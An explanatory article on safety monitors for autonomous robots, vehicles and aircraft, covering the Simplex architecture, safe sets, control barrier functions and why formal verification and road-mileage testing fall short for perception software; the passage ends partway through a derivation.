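# Safety monitors for autonomous systems whose control software is hard to verify

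## What is a safety monitor?

A safety monitor is a device that watches an autonomous machine, such as a robot, a driverless vehicle or an aircraft, and overrides it before it harms anyone. It is separate from the machine's control software and much simpler. Engineers add monitors because the control software is often too complicated to check completely, and because the machines work in places too varied to reproduce in tests. News reports about robotaxis often use the term differently, to mean an employee who rides along and can stop the car.

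The factory robot in SAPHARI, a European research project on robots that share space with people, is one machine that needs a monitor. It has a wheeled base with a jointed arm on top. The arm takes boxes of parts from shelves and workstations and either puts them down elsewhere or loads them onto the base, which carries them across a floor where people are walking. A sensor detects nearby obstacles, but it measures their distance from the base, so an arm stretched out over the edge can hit someone the base would miss. A box can also slide off if the robot drives too fast. In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) worked out rules by which a monitor could prevent both accidents.

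### The main controller and the monitor

The main controller is the software that plans the robot's route, moves its arm and picks the next box. The monitor does none of this. If the robot delivers a box to the wrong shelf, the monitor does nothing, because nobody is in danger. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which produces the main industrial standard for electronic safety systems, says such a monitor is there to ensure "safe, not necessarily correct, actions" (IEC, 2000).

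The main controller can be a person instead of software, such as a pilot or a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. The patient example comes from *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button. Adding a monitor does not justify a careless design for the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial written largely with aircraft in mind, presents the monitor as an addition to some existing confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it.

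A safety monitor has three parts: observations from sensors, such as speed, distance or the position of an arm; a rule for deciding when to intervene; and interventions, such as braking or locking a joint. Machin and colleagues require all three to be independent of the main controller, so that one broken sensor or crashed computer cannot disable both the monitor and the controller. They then assume that the whole safety channel, including its sensors, works perfectly, and leave it to engineers to approximate this with duplicate hardware and careful checking.

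A safety monitor can react to a hazard only if its sensors detect it. In July 2016, a security robot made by Knightscope drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley and slightly injured him. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) reports that the child had fallen to the ground and the robot did not detect him. A monitor using the same sensors would not have reacted either.

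In real designs, the monitor is not always fully separate from the controller. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's main controller is ordinary, unverified open-source navigation software. The monitor is a separate program with one verified rule, which stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. The two programs make decisions separately, but in the simulated version they both rely on the same laser scanner, so if it misses an obstacle, neither program detects it.

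### Invariants, triggers and margins

To write a rule, an engineer first has to say what must never happen. In a simple example from Machin and colleagues, harm is certain once a robot moves faster than 3 m/s. The safety invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, is then "the speed never exceeds 3 m/s". They treat any violation as immediate and irreversible damage, so the monitor has to act before one occurs. It acts when a trigger condition is met, which in this example is a speed above 2 m/s. The complete rule is "if the speed is greater than 2 m/s, apply the emergency brake".

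These two numbers sort everything the robot can do into three kinds of state:

- Above 3 m/s the robot is in a catastrophic state, where the invariant is broken.
- Between 2 and 3 m/s it is in a warning state. Nothing bad has happened, but the monitor must intervene.
- Up to 2 m/s it is in a safe state, and the monitor leaves it alone.

Every route from a safe state to a catastrophic one must pass through at least one warning state. This is easy to ensure for speed, because a robot cannot get from 1.9 m/s to 3.1 m/s without passing through the speeds in between. The warning states must also give the monitor enough time to act. If the robot's motors can accelerate it at 2 m/s², it needs half a second to go from 2 to 3 m/s, and in that time the monitor has to read the speed, apply its rule and get the brakes to overpower the motors. On a downhill slope it has less time. Machin and colleagues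 therefore note that a braking intervention counts as effective only under stated assumptions, such as a maximum slope and motor torque.

The same is true of distance limits. A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² will stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at about 0.3 m/s or less, so a 5 cm rule like the one on the nuclear inspection robot protects only a slow machine.

Because of the margin, the monitor prevents speeds between 2 and 3 m/s, which make up a third of the harmless range in this example. Better brakes or a faster sensor would let the engineer raise the trigger to, say, 2.7 m/s and recover some of that range.

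### Actions, inhibitions and alarms

Some hazards allow no margin. The SAPHARI robot must not drive above a certain low speed with its arm extended beyond the base. The monitor's arm sensor gives only two readings, "above the base" and "extended", so there is no intermediate reading to serve as a warning. If the arm starts to extend while the robot is driving fast, it is too late to brake, so the monitor has to prevent the arm from extending at that speed.

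Machin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. An action changes what the machine is doing, as when the monitor applies the emergency brake. An inhibition prevents a change, as when the monitor locks the arm in its folded position. Either kind can have a precondition. Locking the wheels, for example, is a sensible way to keep a stationary robot from moving, but it is dangerous at full speed. The SAPHARI robot's monitor uses both kinds. If the arm is out and the robot is approaching the speed limit, the monitor brakes. If the arm is folded and the robot is near or above the limit, the monitor locks the arm and lets the robot keep driving.

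Actions and inhibitions also differ in how much they restrict the robot. Braking, an action, forces the robot out of its current state, so it can never cruise just under the speed limit with its arm extended. Locking the arm, an inhibition, only prevents the robot from using the arm while it is moving fast. Inhibitions therefore look better in theory, but the method also assumes that they take effect instantly, which real locks do not quite do. Machin and colleagues concede that engineers may prefer actions in practice.

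Many existing monitors offer only a very limited set of interventions, such as permanently cutting the power, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a page by LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where most of this work was done. The alternative is a set of temporary interventions that the monitor switches on and off as the situation changes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor that also grades its interventions, designed for robots that work alongside people. It sorts each moment into one of four risk levels using the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the force of any contact and an emergency signal. It then chooses the mildest permitted response: carry on, slow down, make a protective stop, or make an emergency stop.

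Other monitors only check a running system against its specification and report any violation, which is called runtime verification. According to *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues contrasts this with runtime enforcement, which blocks or alters the unsafe action. Reporting is enough when someone can respond. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 fighter went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that he could not respond to the spoken warnings in the cockpit or to his instructor shouting over the radio. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, which saved him. From here on, "monitor" means a device that can intervene.

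### Where the idea comes from

The idea came to robotics from computer security. Designers of secure computers had long tried to put everything that secrecy depends on into a security kernel, a small core of the operating system. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the software cannot leak secrets. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could also protect people, and concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is doing something one should not, such as driving into a forbidden area. The guarantee does not extend to faults of omission, such as never delivering the box. A monitor with its own brakes can make up for some omissions, such as the main controller failing to slow down, but it cannot take over the delivery.

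Industrial engineers developed a similar device, which the 2000 edition of the standard IEC 61508 calls a "safety bag". It is an external monitor that runs on its own computer, is written to a different specification, and keeps the main computer from entering an unsafe state. Machin and colleagues took their definition of a monitor from this standard. Newer guidance uses the name "diverse monitor" instead. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2025) describes a version that can share a computer with the main controller if it has separate memory and its own clock.

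The third source is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a sophisticated controller that nobody can verify with a simple verified one, and switches to the simple one when the sophisticated one is about to take the system into a state it cannot recover from. Sha explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. The fast program may rearrange the items on a list, but a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or altering any. When the fast program finishes, a single pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. If they are out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

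The result is always correctly sorted, no matter which fast program is used, and even if a person does the sorting by hand. This works because checking that a list is in order is far easier than proving that a clever program will always put it in order. For physical machines, Sha admits that one often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct, only whether the machine will still be recoverable after carrying it out, but this second check is enough for safety.

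These devices now go by several names. Aviation engineers use the term runtime assurance. Control engineers call the device a safety filter because it sits between the main controller and the motors, passes safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones. Researchers who train software by trial and error call it a shield, and use it to keep the software from doing damage while it learns. Researchers also still use Simplex as a template. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), for example, builds on it to protect machines whose controllers rely on machine learning.

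### What a good monitor has to be

A monitor should be small and simple enough that engineers can prove it correct or test it exhaustively. Otherwise, they have only moved the verification problem from the controller to the monitor. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, already complained that security kernels, which were meant to be small, tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured". Houtermans lists the over-complex monitor, which rebuilds parts of the controller it is supposed to check, among the common mistakes in industry. The mistake is easy to make. A monitor that has to recognise people in camera images, for example, needs image-recognition software, and such software is a large part of what made the main controller impossible to verify.

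A monitor should also adapt to its context. A single speed limit is wrong in most places. For example, 2 m/s is needlessly slow in an empty corridor and may be too fast beside a doorway where people step out without looking. The SAPHARI robot also needs a lower limit when it carries boxes on its base, so that they do not slide off. Machin and colleagues first gave its monitor a sensor for boxes and a brake, and found that the only safe rule held the robot to the lower limit even when its base was empty. The rule had to allow for a box appearing on the base at any moment, because braking would come too late if the robot was already going too fast.

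Finally, a monitor should be maximally permissive, meaning that it restricts the machine only where safety requires it. Keeping a vehicle's emergency brakes on permanently would make it safe but, as Machin and colleagues remark, useless. Less extreme versions of this failure are common. Masson, who applied the Toulouse group's method to an airport maintenance robot, reports that when the method finds no satisfactory set of rules, it is often because the only safe rules would stop the robot from doing its job.

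A monitor can be too strict for practical use even if it is maximally permissive, meaning that it restricts the system no more than safety requires, given what it can detect and control. One such monitor made the SAPHARI robot move slowly even when its base was empty, because the monitor had only a brake and a box sensor and could not predict when the next box would arrive.

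## Why not verify or test the control software itself?

Nobody would need a monitor if engineers could show that the main controller never does anything dangerous. They could try to prove this mathematically, or run the machine until its safety record was convincing. People who favour monitors argue that, for software that steers a machine among people, a proof costs too much, a convincing test takes too long, and the results of both apply only under conditions that the machine will eventually leave. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) made the arguments about cost and time for driverless cars, and the evidence on both has changed a good deal since then.

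### What a proof costs now

To verify a program formally, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A proof checker, itself a small program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. According to Jackson and colleagues, its roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take at least 2,500 person-years.

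AI has since removed most of this cost. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel. The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, all written by agents or generated by other tools. The two researchers designed the overall plan and typed 6,058 prompts, typically about 13 words long.

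Two people working for 102 days is a little over half a person-year, roughly a fiftieth of what seL4 took. The comparison is loose because the two proofs cover different properties. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 never corrupts its own internal records, but not that every program eventually gets its turn or that one program cannot spy on another. Still, it is hard to explain a fiftyfold gap by the difference in what was proved.

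Proofs also now take little work to repair. The researchers moved to a new version of the xv6 code 26 times during the project, and each time the old proof no longer matched the code. The agents typically needed 35 minutes and two prompts to fix it, although the worst case took 12 hours. Hobbs and colleagues count it as an advantage of monitors that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the monitor's proof. This advantage matters less for conventional code, because repeating a proof is no longer much of a burden there.

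Progress was fast in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported an automated system that proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems it attempted. In July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave an ordinary AI coding agent the 4,257 core theorems of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Experts can spend days on one such proof. When the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to thirty times. It proved every theorem. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections.

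Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries, working on the compiled code that the processor runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to give up on proof for conventional software.

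### No formula for a pedestrian

In each of these projects, somebody could say exactly what to prove. The Iris theorems already existed, so the agent only had to find proofs. For the 123 libraries, the team converted existing automated tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude then proved that the code does not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, a property one can state without knowing what a library is for.

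Even for conventional software, people get specifications wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software, and the proof tool confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. One of the programs implemented SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. Its agent had swapped two items in the formula from which both computers calculate their shared keys, but the proofs still succeeded because the specification didn't include the formula. Philipp discovered the mistake only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with a standard SSH program and the result was gibberish.

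AI can write specifications too, but less reliably than it can write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a test in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude more or less reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm instead of describing the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts, but other people ran the test.

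Someone therefore has to read the specification, which is feasible if it is short. To learn what Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved about xv6, a reader needs to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and an existing formal description of the processor, but not the 1.6 million lines of proof.

Nobody can write the specification for a driverless car's perception software. The software takes in camera images and returns a list of objects. To prove that the list includes a pedestrian whenever an image shows one, engineers would need a mathematical definition of the images that show a pedestrian, in terms of the brightness and colour of millions of pixels. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write such a definition. Training another neural network to recognise pedestrians and using it as the specification would not help,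 since engineers would then have to verify that network.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. One can state exactly what an engine must do, but no formula defines a good seat. Pedestrians are a slightly different problem because people rarely disagree about whether someone is standing in the road, but they still cannot express what they see as a formula. The missing specification is therefore a firmer obstacle than the effort of proving software correct, and making proofs easier does not remove it.

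### What can be proved about neural networks

Researchers can prove some things about a neural network without defining a pedestrian. For example, they can prove that small changes to one correctly classified photograph, say up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel, never alter the network's answer. The basic method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2x − 3y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output must then lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each label's score. If "pedestrian" scores highest throughout those ranges, the proof is complete.

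The ranges widen from layer to layer and can become too wide to show whether the property being checked holds. Tools such as β-CROWN then split the problem into cases and calculate narrower ranges for each. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues judged that verification did not scale to deep networks. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, it now works on realistic networks of the size used for control and perception. It does not extend to whole foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks that some newer robots and vehicles use.

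However, a result about one photograph covers only that photograph and its near copies. The network may still fail to detect the same person in the rain or carrying a mattress.

Proofs about control networks are more useful, because the networks' inputs and outputs have a clear meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project in which researchers verified emergency-braking controllers that had learned by trial and error, analysing each network together with a mathematical model of the car. The goal can be stated simply as keeping the distance to the obstacle above zero. Where engineers can get such a proof, a monitor for the same hazard adds less. But the proof assumes the measured distance is correct, and in a real car that distance may come from the perception software that nobody can verify.

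A manufacturer could also run two different versions of the main software and compare their outputs. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) objects that neither version has been shown to be safe, and that a single cause can make both fail at once. It is also unclear what the car should do when the two disagree.

### How many miles are enough?

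Road testing requires no specification, because engineers only have to let the cars drive and count the crashes. Jackson and colleagues call statistical testing the gold standard for products such as medicines, because the result does not depend on how the product was designed. But road deaths are rare, so showing that a car causes fewer of them takes a very long test.

How long can be worked out in a few lines. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly this dangerous, and that deaths happen independently and at a constant rate r. The probability that the fleet drives m miles without a death is then

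e^(−rm), with r = 1.09 / 100,000,000.

If that probability is only 5% and no death has occurred, one can say with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. This happens when rm = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so

m = 2.996 × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles.

The same calculation works for any rare event. The test has to run without an event for about three times the average interval between events. If one person dies during the test, the fleet needs 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and after two deaths it needs 578 million.

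Jackson and colleagues used the 275-million-mile figure to argue that testing was hopeless for the time being, since Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, had driven only 20 million miles. Five years later, Waymo has nearly reached 275 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

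This distance is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable drivers on the roads where they operate, because injury crashes are common enough to count. If comparable drivers had one every million miles, for example, we would expect about 270 over that distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 49. Chance would typically move the total of 270 by only about 16 in either direction.

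The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate, one would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, and the probability of none would be just over 5%. Even a record of no deaths would fall slightly short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars are any safer than the average human driver. To show that they also reduce deaths by 82%, Waymo would need about 1.5 billion miles without a death. The human rate is an average over all roads, including fast rural ones. If human taxi drivers in cities cause fewer deaths per mile, Waymo would need even more miles to show that its cars are safer than those drivers.

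Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely but not certain, because the crashes that injure people in slow city traffic can have different causes from the crashes that kill. A car might avoid nearly every collision at a junction and still have a rare fault that matters only at 65 miles per hour.

Software updates make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues note that a record of past miles stops being valid evidence once engineers change the code that drove them. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If an average ride is five miles, which is only a guess, the fleet covers 2.5 million miles a week with passengers. Each new version would then need about two years to drive its own 275 million miles, and engineers would have updated the software many times by then.

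That is too strict if taken literally. Most updates change only part of the software, and a new map would not justify discarding a record of 270 million miles. But to decide how much of the old record still counts, engineers have to work out what the update could affect, which again requires understanding the design. This is hard to do for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

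### Surroundings that nobody has arranged

A proof and a test record have a weakness in common. They apply only as long as the world resembles what the engineers assumed or what the cars met during the test. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the safety argument for a system as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the design, R is the safety requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which the design meets the requirement. If one of the assumptions is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer shows whether the system is safe.

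In a traditional factory, engineers make the assumptions true by putting a fence around the robot, so nobody walks into its reach, and delivering parts in the same position every time. An unstructured environment is one that nobody has arranged for the machine, such as a street, a hospital corridor or a field. Engineers cannot list in advance everything that may turn up there. Sifakis and Harel argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) that this defeats the usual form of risk analysis, in which engineers identify every cause of danger at the design stage and build in a remedy for each. Better sensors remove only part of the uncertainty, because some of it is about what will happen next.

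Manufacturers can restore some structure to a vehicle's environment by limiting where and when it operates, for instance to good weather or a separate lane. Törngren and colleagues note that with too many limits, the vehicle is no longer useful.

In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. This happened even though freeways are among the most orderly public roads, with no junctions and normally no pedestrians. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Fortune reported that on November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

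Incidents like this do not show up in a count of injury crashes, however long the count continues. They are still a warning, because a construction site can contain workers, machinery and unfinished road surface. They also show how quickly surroundings change, since a freeway that a car has driven safely a thousand times can be closed the next day.

Rushby gives two examples from commercial aviation, where the software had passed strict certification. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random measurements. The unit that supplied them had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, and the restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two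 computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks. The one in charge was calculating the right commands but had a fault that kept it from sending them. The backup system did not start because it was designed for when both computers had failed.

Based on experience of this kind, Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of software failures. This is one expert's judgement rather than a count of accidents. Certified aircraft software also meets its written requirements unusually well, so its remaining failures are mostly of other kinds. A driverless car may well fail more often for simpler reasons.

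The two aircraft also show that a monitor can help even if its designers did not foresee the cause of a failure, as long as it can detect the dangerous result. For the A340, Rushby suggests a rule that the fuel pumps must run at least once an hour, which would have worked whatever the fault in the computers. The 777 was harder, because it is not always possible to tell which sensor is faulty. The Waymo freeway case is similarly hard. A monitor that only prevents collisions would not have helped, because the cars were not about to hit anything. A monitor that enforced a rule against entering closed roads would have to detect closures, and the main software had just failed to respond properly to one.

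### When a good record is enough

Waymo's record also supports the opposite conclusion, that more miles and better training will make these machines safe enough without a separate monitor. Even Sifakis and Harel, who want more checking during operation, think simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system.

This view is strong for large fleets. A road test covers the whole system, including the sensors, the brakes and mistakes in the specification that a proof would miss. Philipp found the swapped SSH items in the same way, by running the program. Because the cars run similar software, engineers can correct the whole fleet when one car meets a new situation. Injury crashes are frequent enough to show within months whether safety is improving or worsening. If a fleet really causes 82% fewer injury crashes, holding it back until someone finds a formal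 guarantee means more people get hurt.

A driving record is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, even for a large fleet. The mileage calculation assumes that deaths happen independently and at a constant rate. When a company sends the same faulty update to thousands of cars, neither assumption holds, and many cars can fail in the same way on the same day. Road testing also puts people at risk while the record is still short. If a new fleet were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die in its first 275 million miles.

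Statistics are of little use for machines built in small numbers. Hobbs and colleagues give the aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb above, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. The nuclear inspection robot may be one of a handful and work for a few thousand hours in its life. Its engineers will never have a record long enough to rule out a rare accident, so they have to rely on what they can establish about the design. The robot's 5 cm rule is much easier to check than its navigation software.

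## How does a monitor keep an unverified controller safe?

A monitor keeps a machine safe by letting it enter only situations that a simple, verified manoeuvre could get it out of. To do this, the monitor has to check each command from the main controller before it reaches the motors.

### Why checking for a violation is too late

A simpler monitor that checked only whether the safety invariant holds at this moment could intervene too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and driving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The invariant still holds because the car has not touched the wall, but the car will hit it in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes can prevent that.

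They therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state means everything that matters for the machine's motion, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the safety invariant holds now. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states from which the machine can keep the invariant true forever with the brakes and motors it has. The car near the wall is in the constraint set but not the safe set. If its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second, it must be at least 125 metres from the wall at its current speed to be in the safe set.

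For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the edge of the safe set by hand. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a shelf. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to react and then slow it at 2 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), which here is 4/4 = 1 m. The robot therefore needs a total of 1.4 m of clear floor to stop.

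The monitor checks the clear distance ten times a second, and the robot travels 0.2 m between checks. Since the robot needs 1.4 m to stop, the monitor has to brake whenever less than 1.6 m are clear. If it braked only below 1.4 m, it could find 1.45 m of clear floor and do nothing, leaving 1.25 m at the next check, which is too little to stop before the shelf.

Even 1.6 m is enough only if the robot keeps a constant speed between checks. If the main controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the robot reaches 2.1 m/s and needs about 1.73 m. So the monitor has to account for the controller's command as well as the robot's current position and speed.

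### Why the guarantee holds for any controller

The basic procedure is the same at every check:

1. The main controller sends a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to calculate the state that the command would produce by the next check.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If it is not, the monitor applies the backup controller's command instead.

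The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the machine is in the safe set at one check. If the monitor passes the command, the machine will be in the safe set at the next check, because the monitor has just calculated that it will. If the monitor uses the backup controller, the machine will also be there, because engineers chose a set that the machine never leaves under that controller. The same reasoning applies to every later check, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it, and the safety invariant holds throughout.

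This argument holds however the main controller chooses its commands, even if it picks them at random, so engineers only have to verify the model, the backup controller and the check.

The proof depends on its assumptions. The monitor needs an accurate measurement of the machine's state, which its sensors may not provide, and it has to finish calculating before the next check. The model also has to be accurate. If a wet floor halves the delivery robot's braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.6 m to stop instead of 1.6 m, and a monitor that still uses the old figure will brake too late.

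Engineers usually add a buffer for such errors by giving the monitor a set somewhat smaller than the true safe set. Hobbs and colleagues advise choosing a backup controller that steers the machine back into the smaller set if a gust or a bump pushes it out.

### Switching to a backup controller

Sha's Simplex architecture follows this procedure most directly. Engineers work out the safe set before the machine goes into service and write it as a formula. During operation, the monitor puts the predicted state into the formula and switches to the backup controller if the result is negative.

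Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Engineers call this model a double integrator because the command sets the acceleration, which changes the speed, which changes the position. Let x1 be the position in metres, with the obstacle at 0, so x1 = −4 means four metres short of it. Let x2 be the speed towards the obstacle. The command u is the acceleration and ranges from −1 m/s² (full braking) to 1 m/s².

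Full braking takes x2²/2 metres, and the distance available is −x1. The vehicle can stop in time if −x1 is at least x2²/2. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

h = −2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

At four metres and 2 m/s, h is 8 − 4 = 4, and the vehicle can stop with distance to spare. At two metres and 2 m/s, h is 0, and the vehicle can only just stop. If h is negative, a collision is inevitable, so no controller could make the safe set larger with these brakes.

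Suppose the vehicle starts at rest 1.75 m from the obstacle, the main controller commands full acceleration the whole time, and the monitor checks ten times a second. For the first 1.3 seconds, the monitor lets the command through. The vehicle is then moving at 1.3 m/s with about 0.9 m to go. Another tenth of a second of acceleration would make h negative, so the monitor switches to full braking.

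Once the vehicle has slowed to 0.2 m/s, it has just enough room to accelerate fully for another tenth of a second. The monitor hands control back, the vehicle lurches forward, and the monitor brakes again. Control engineers call this rapid switching "chatter". It wears out brakes and motors and is unpleasant for passengers.

One remedy is to latch the backup controller, which means keeping it in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition. The F-16's collision avoidance system, for example, holds its pull-up until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. On other machines, the backup can stay in charge until a person has looked into the problem.

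The hard part of Simplex is calculating the safe set in advance. An overestimate is dangerous, and an underestimate makes the monitor switch long before it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem for a path-following wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They gave the monitor several backup controllers and calculated in advance which states each one can recover from under different conditions. While the robot drives, the monitor builds the safe set for the current conditions from these stored results.

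The main controller in the hardware tests had learned to drive by imitating examples. The monitor kept the robot safe, even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The proof depends on the worst-case time because a correct decision does not protect anyone if it arrives late.

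Simplex has many variants. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one, Neural Simplex, in which the backup controller sends limited information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary switching.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

For many machines, nobody can write down a useful formula for the safe set. For an aircraft flying low over mountains, the formula would depend on the speed, the bank angle, the dive angle and the shape of every ridge nearby. But the monitor only has to check whether the next state is in the set, which it can do by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state.

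This requires a small set of final states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still away from any obstacle. At each check, the monitor

1. calculates the state that the main controller's command would produce,
2. simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state,
3. passes the command if the invariant holds at every simulated point and the manoeuvre ends in one of the known safe states, and
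4. otherwise starts the backup manoeuvre immediately.

The F-16 system similarly keeps predicting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path comes within a margin of the ground.

The manoeuvre has to end in a known safe state because a simulation covers only a limited time. Ten simulated seconds without a crash show that the next ten seconds are safe, but by then the aircraft may have cleared one ridge and be heading for a higher one. If the manoeuvre ends in a state where the machine can safely stay, a short simulation is enough for a permanent guarantee. The induction still works because the monitor passes a command only after confirming a complete escape route from the next state. If it rejects the following command, that route is still available.

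The monitor can also store a route back to safety, so the software that finds the route does not have to be reliable. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), the main controller submits a series of future commands at each step, and the monitor simulates them to check whether they lead to a region where a verified backup controller can take over. If they do, the monitor carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the main controller later fails to submit a series that works, the monitor carries out the stored commands and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently.

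The machine can therefore pass through states that the backup controller could not handle on its own. But at every step, the main controller has to plan a way back to states the backup can handle, and the monitor has to simulate that plan.

Simulation has its own sources of error. One is that it calculates the vehicle's state only at separate moments. If these are 0.1 seconds apart, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels two metres between them, and the simulation can miss a collision with a narrow post. Engineers use shorter time steps or wider safety margins to deal with this.

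Errors in the model also grow with the length of the manoeuvre. They are especially concerning if a neural network learned the model from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, warns that errors can accumulate over a simulated path, and that software choosing between actions tends to pick those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Engineers can shorten the simulation by identifying additional safe final states in advance, so that the machine reaches one sooner.

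### Changing the command as little as possible

The vehicle in the switching example went from full acceleration to full braking in one step. A filter avoids this by limiting the command gradually as the obstacle gets closer. It uses the same quantity h, which engineers call a control barrier function when they use it in this way. The filter lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left:

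dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If this condition always holds, then h is at least h(0)·e^(−γt) after t seconds. It can get closer and closer to zero but never drop below it.

The next step is to turn this into a limit on the command. Position changes at the rate x2 and speed at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −2·x2 − 2·x2·u = −2·x2·(1 + u).

The condition becomes −2·x2·(1 + u) ≥ −γh. Dividing by −2·x2, which is negative while the vehicle is approaching the obstacle, reverses the inequality and gives

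u ≤ γh/(2·x2) − 1.

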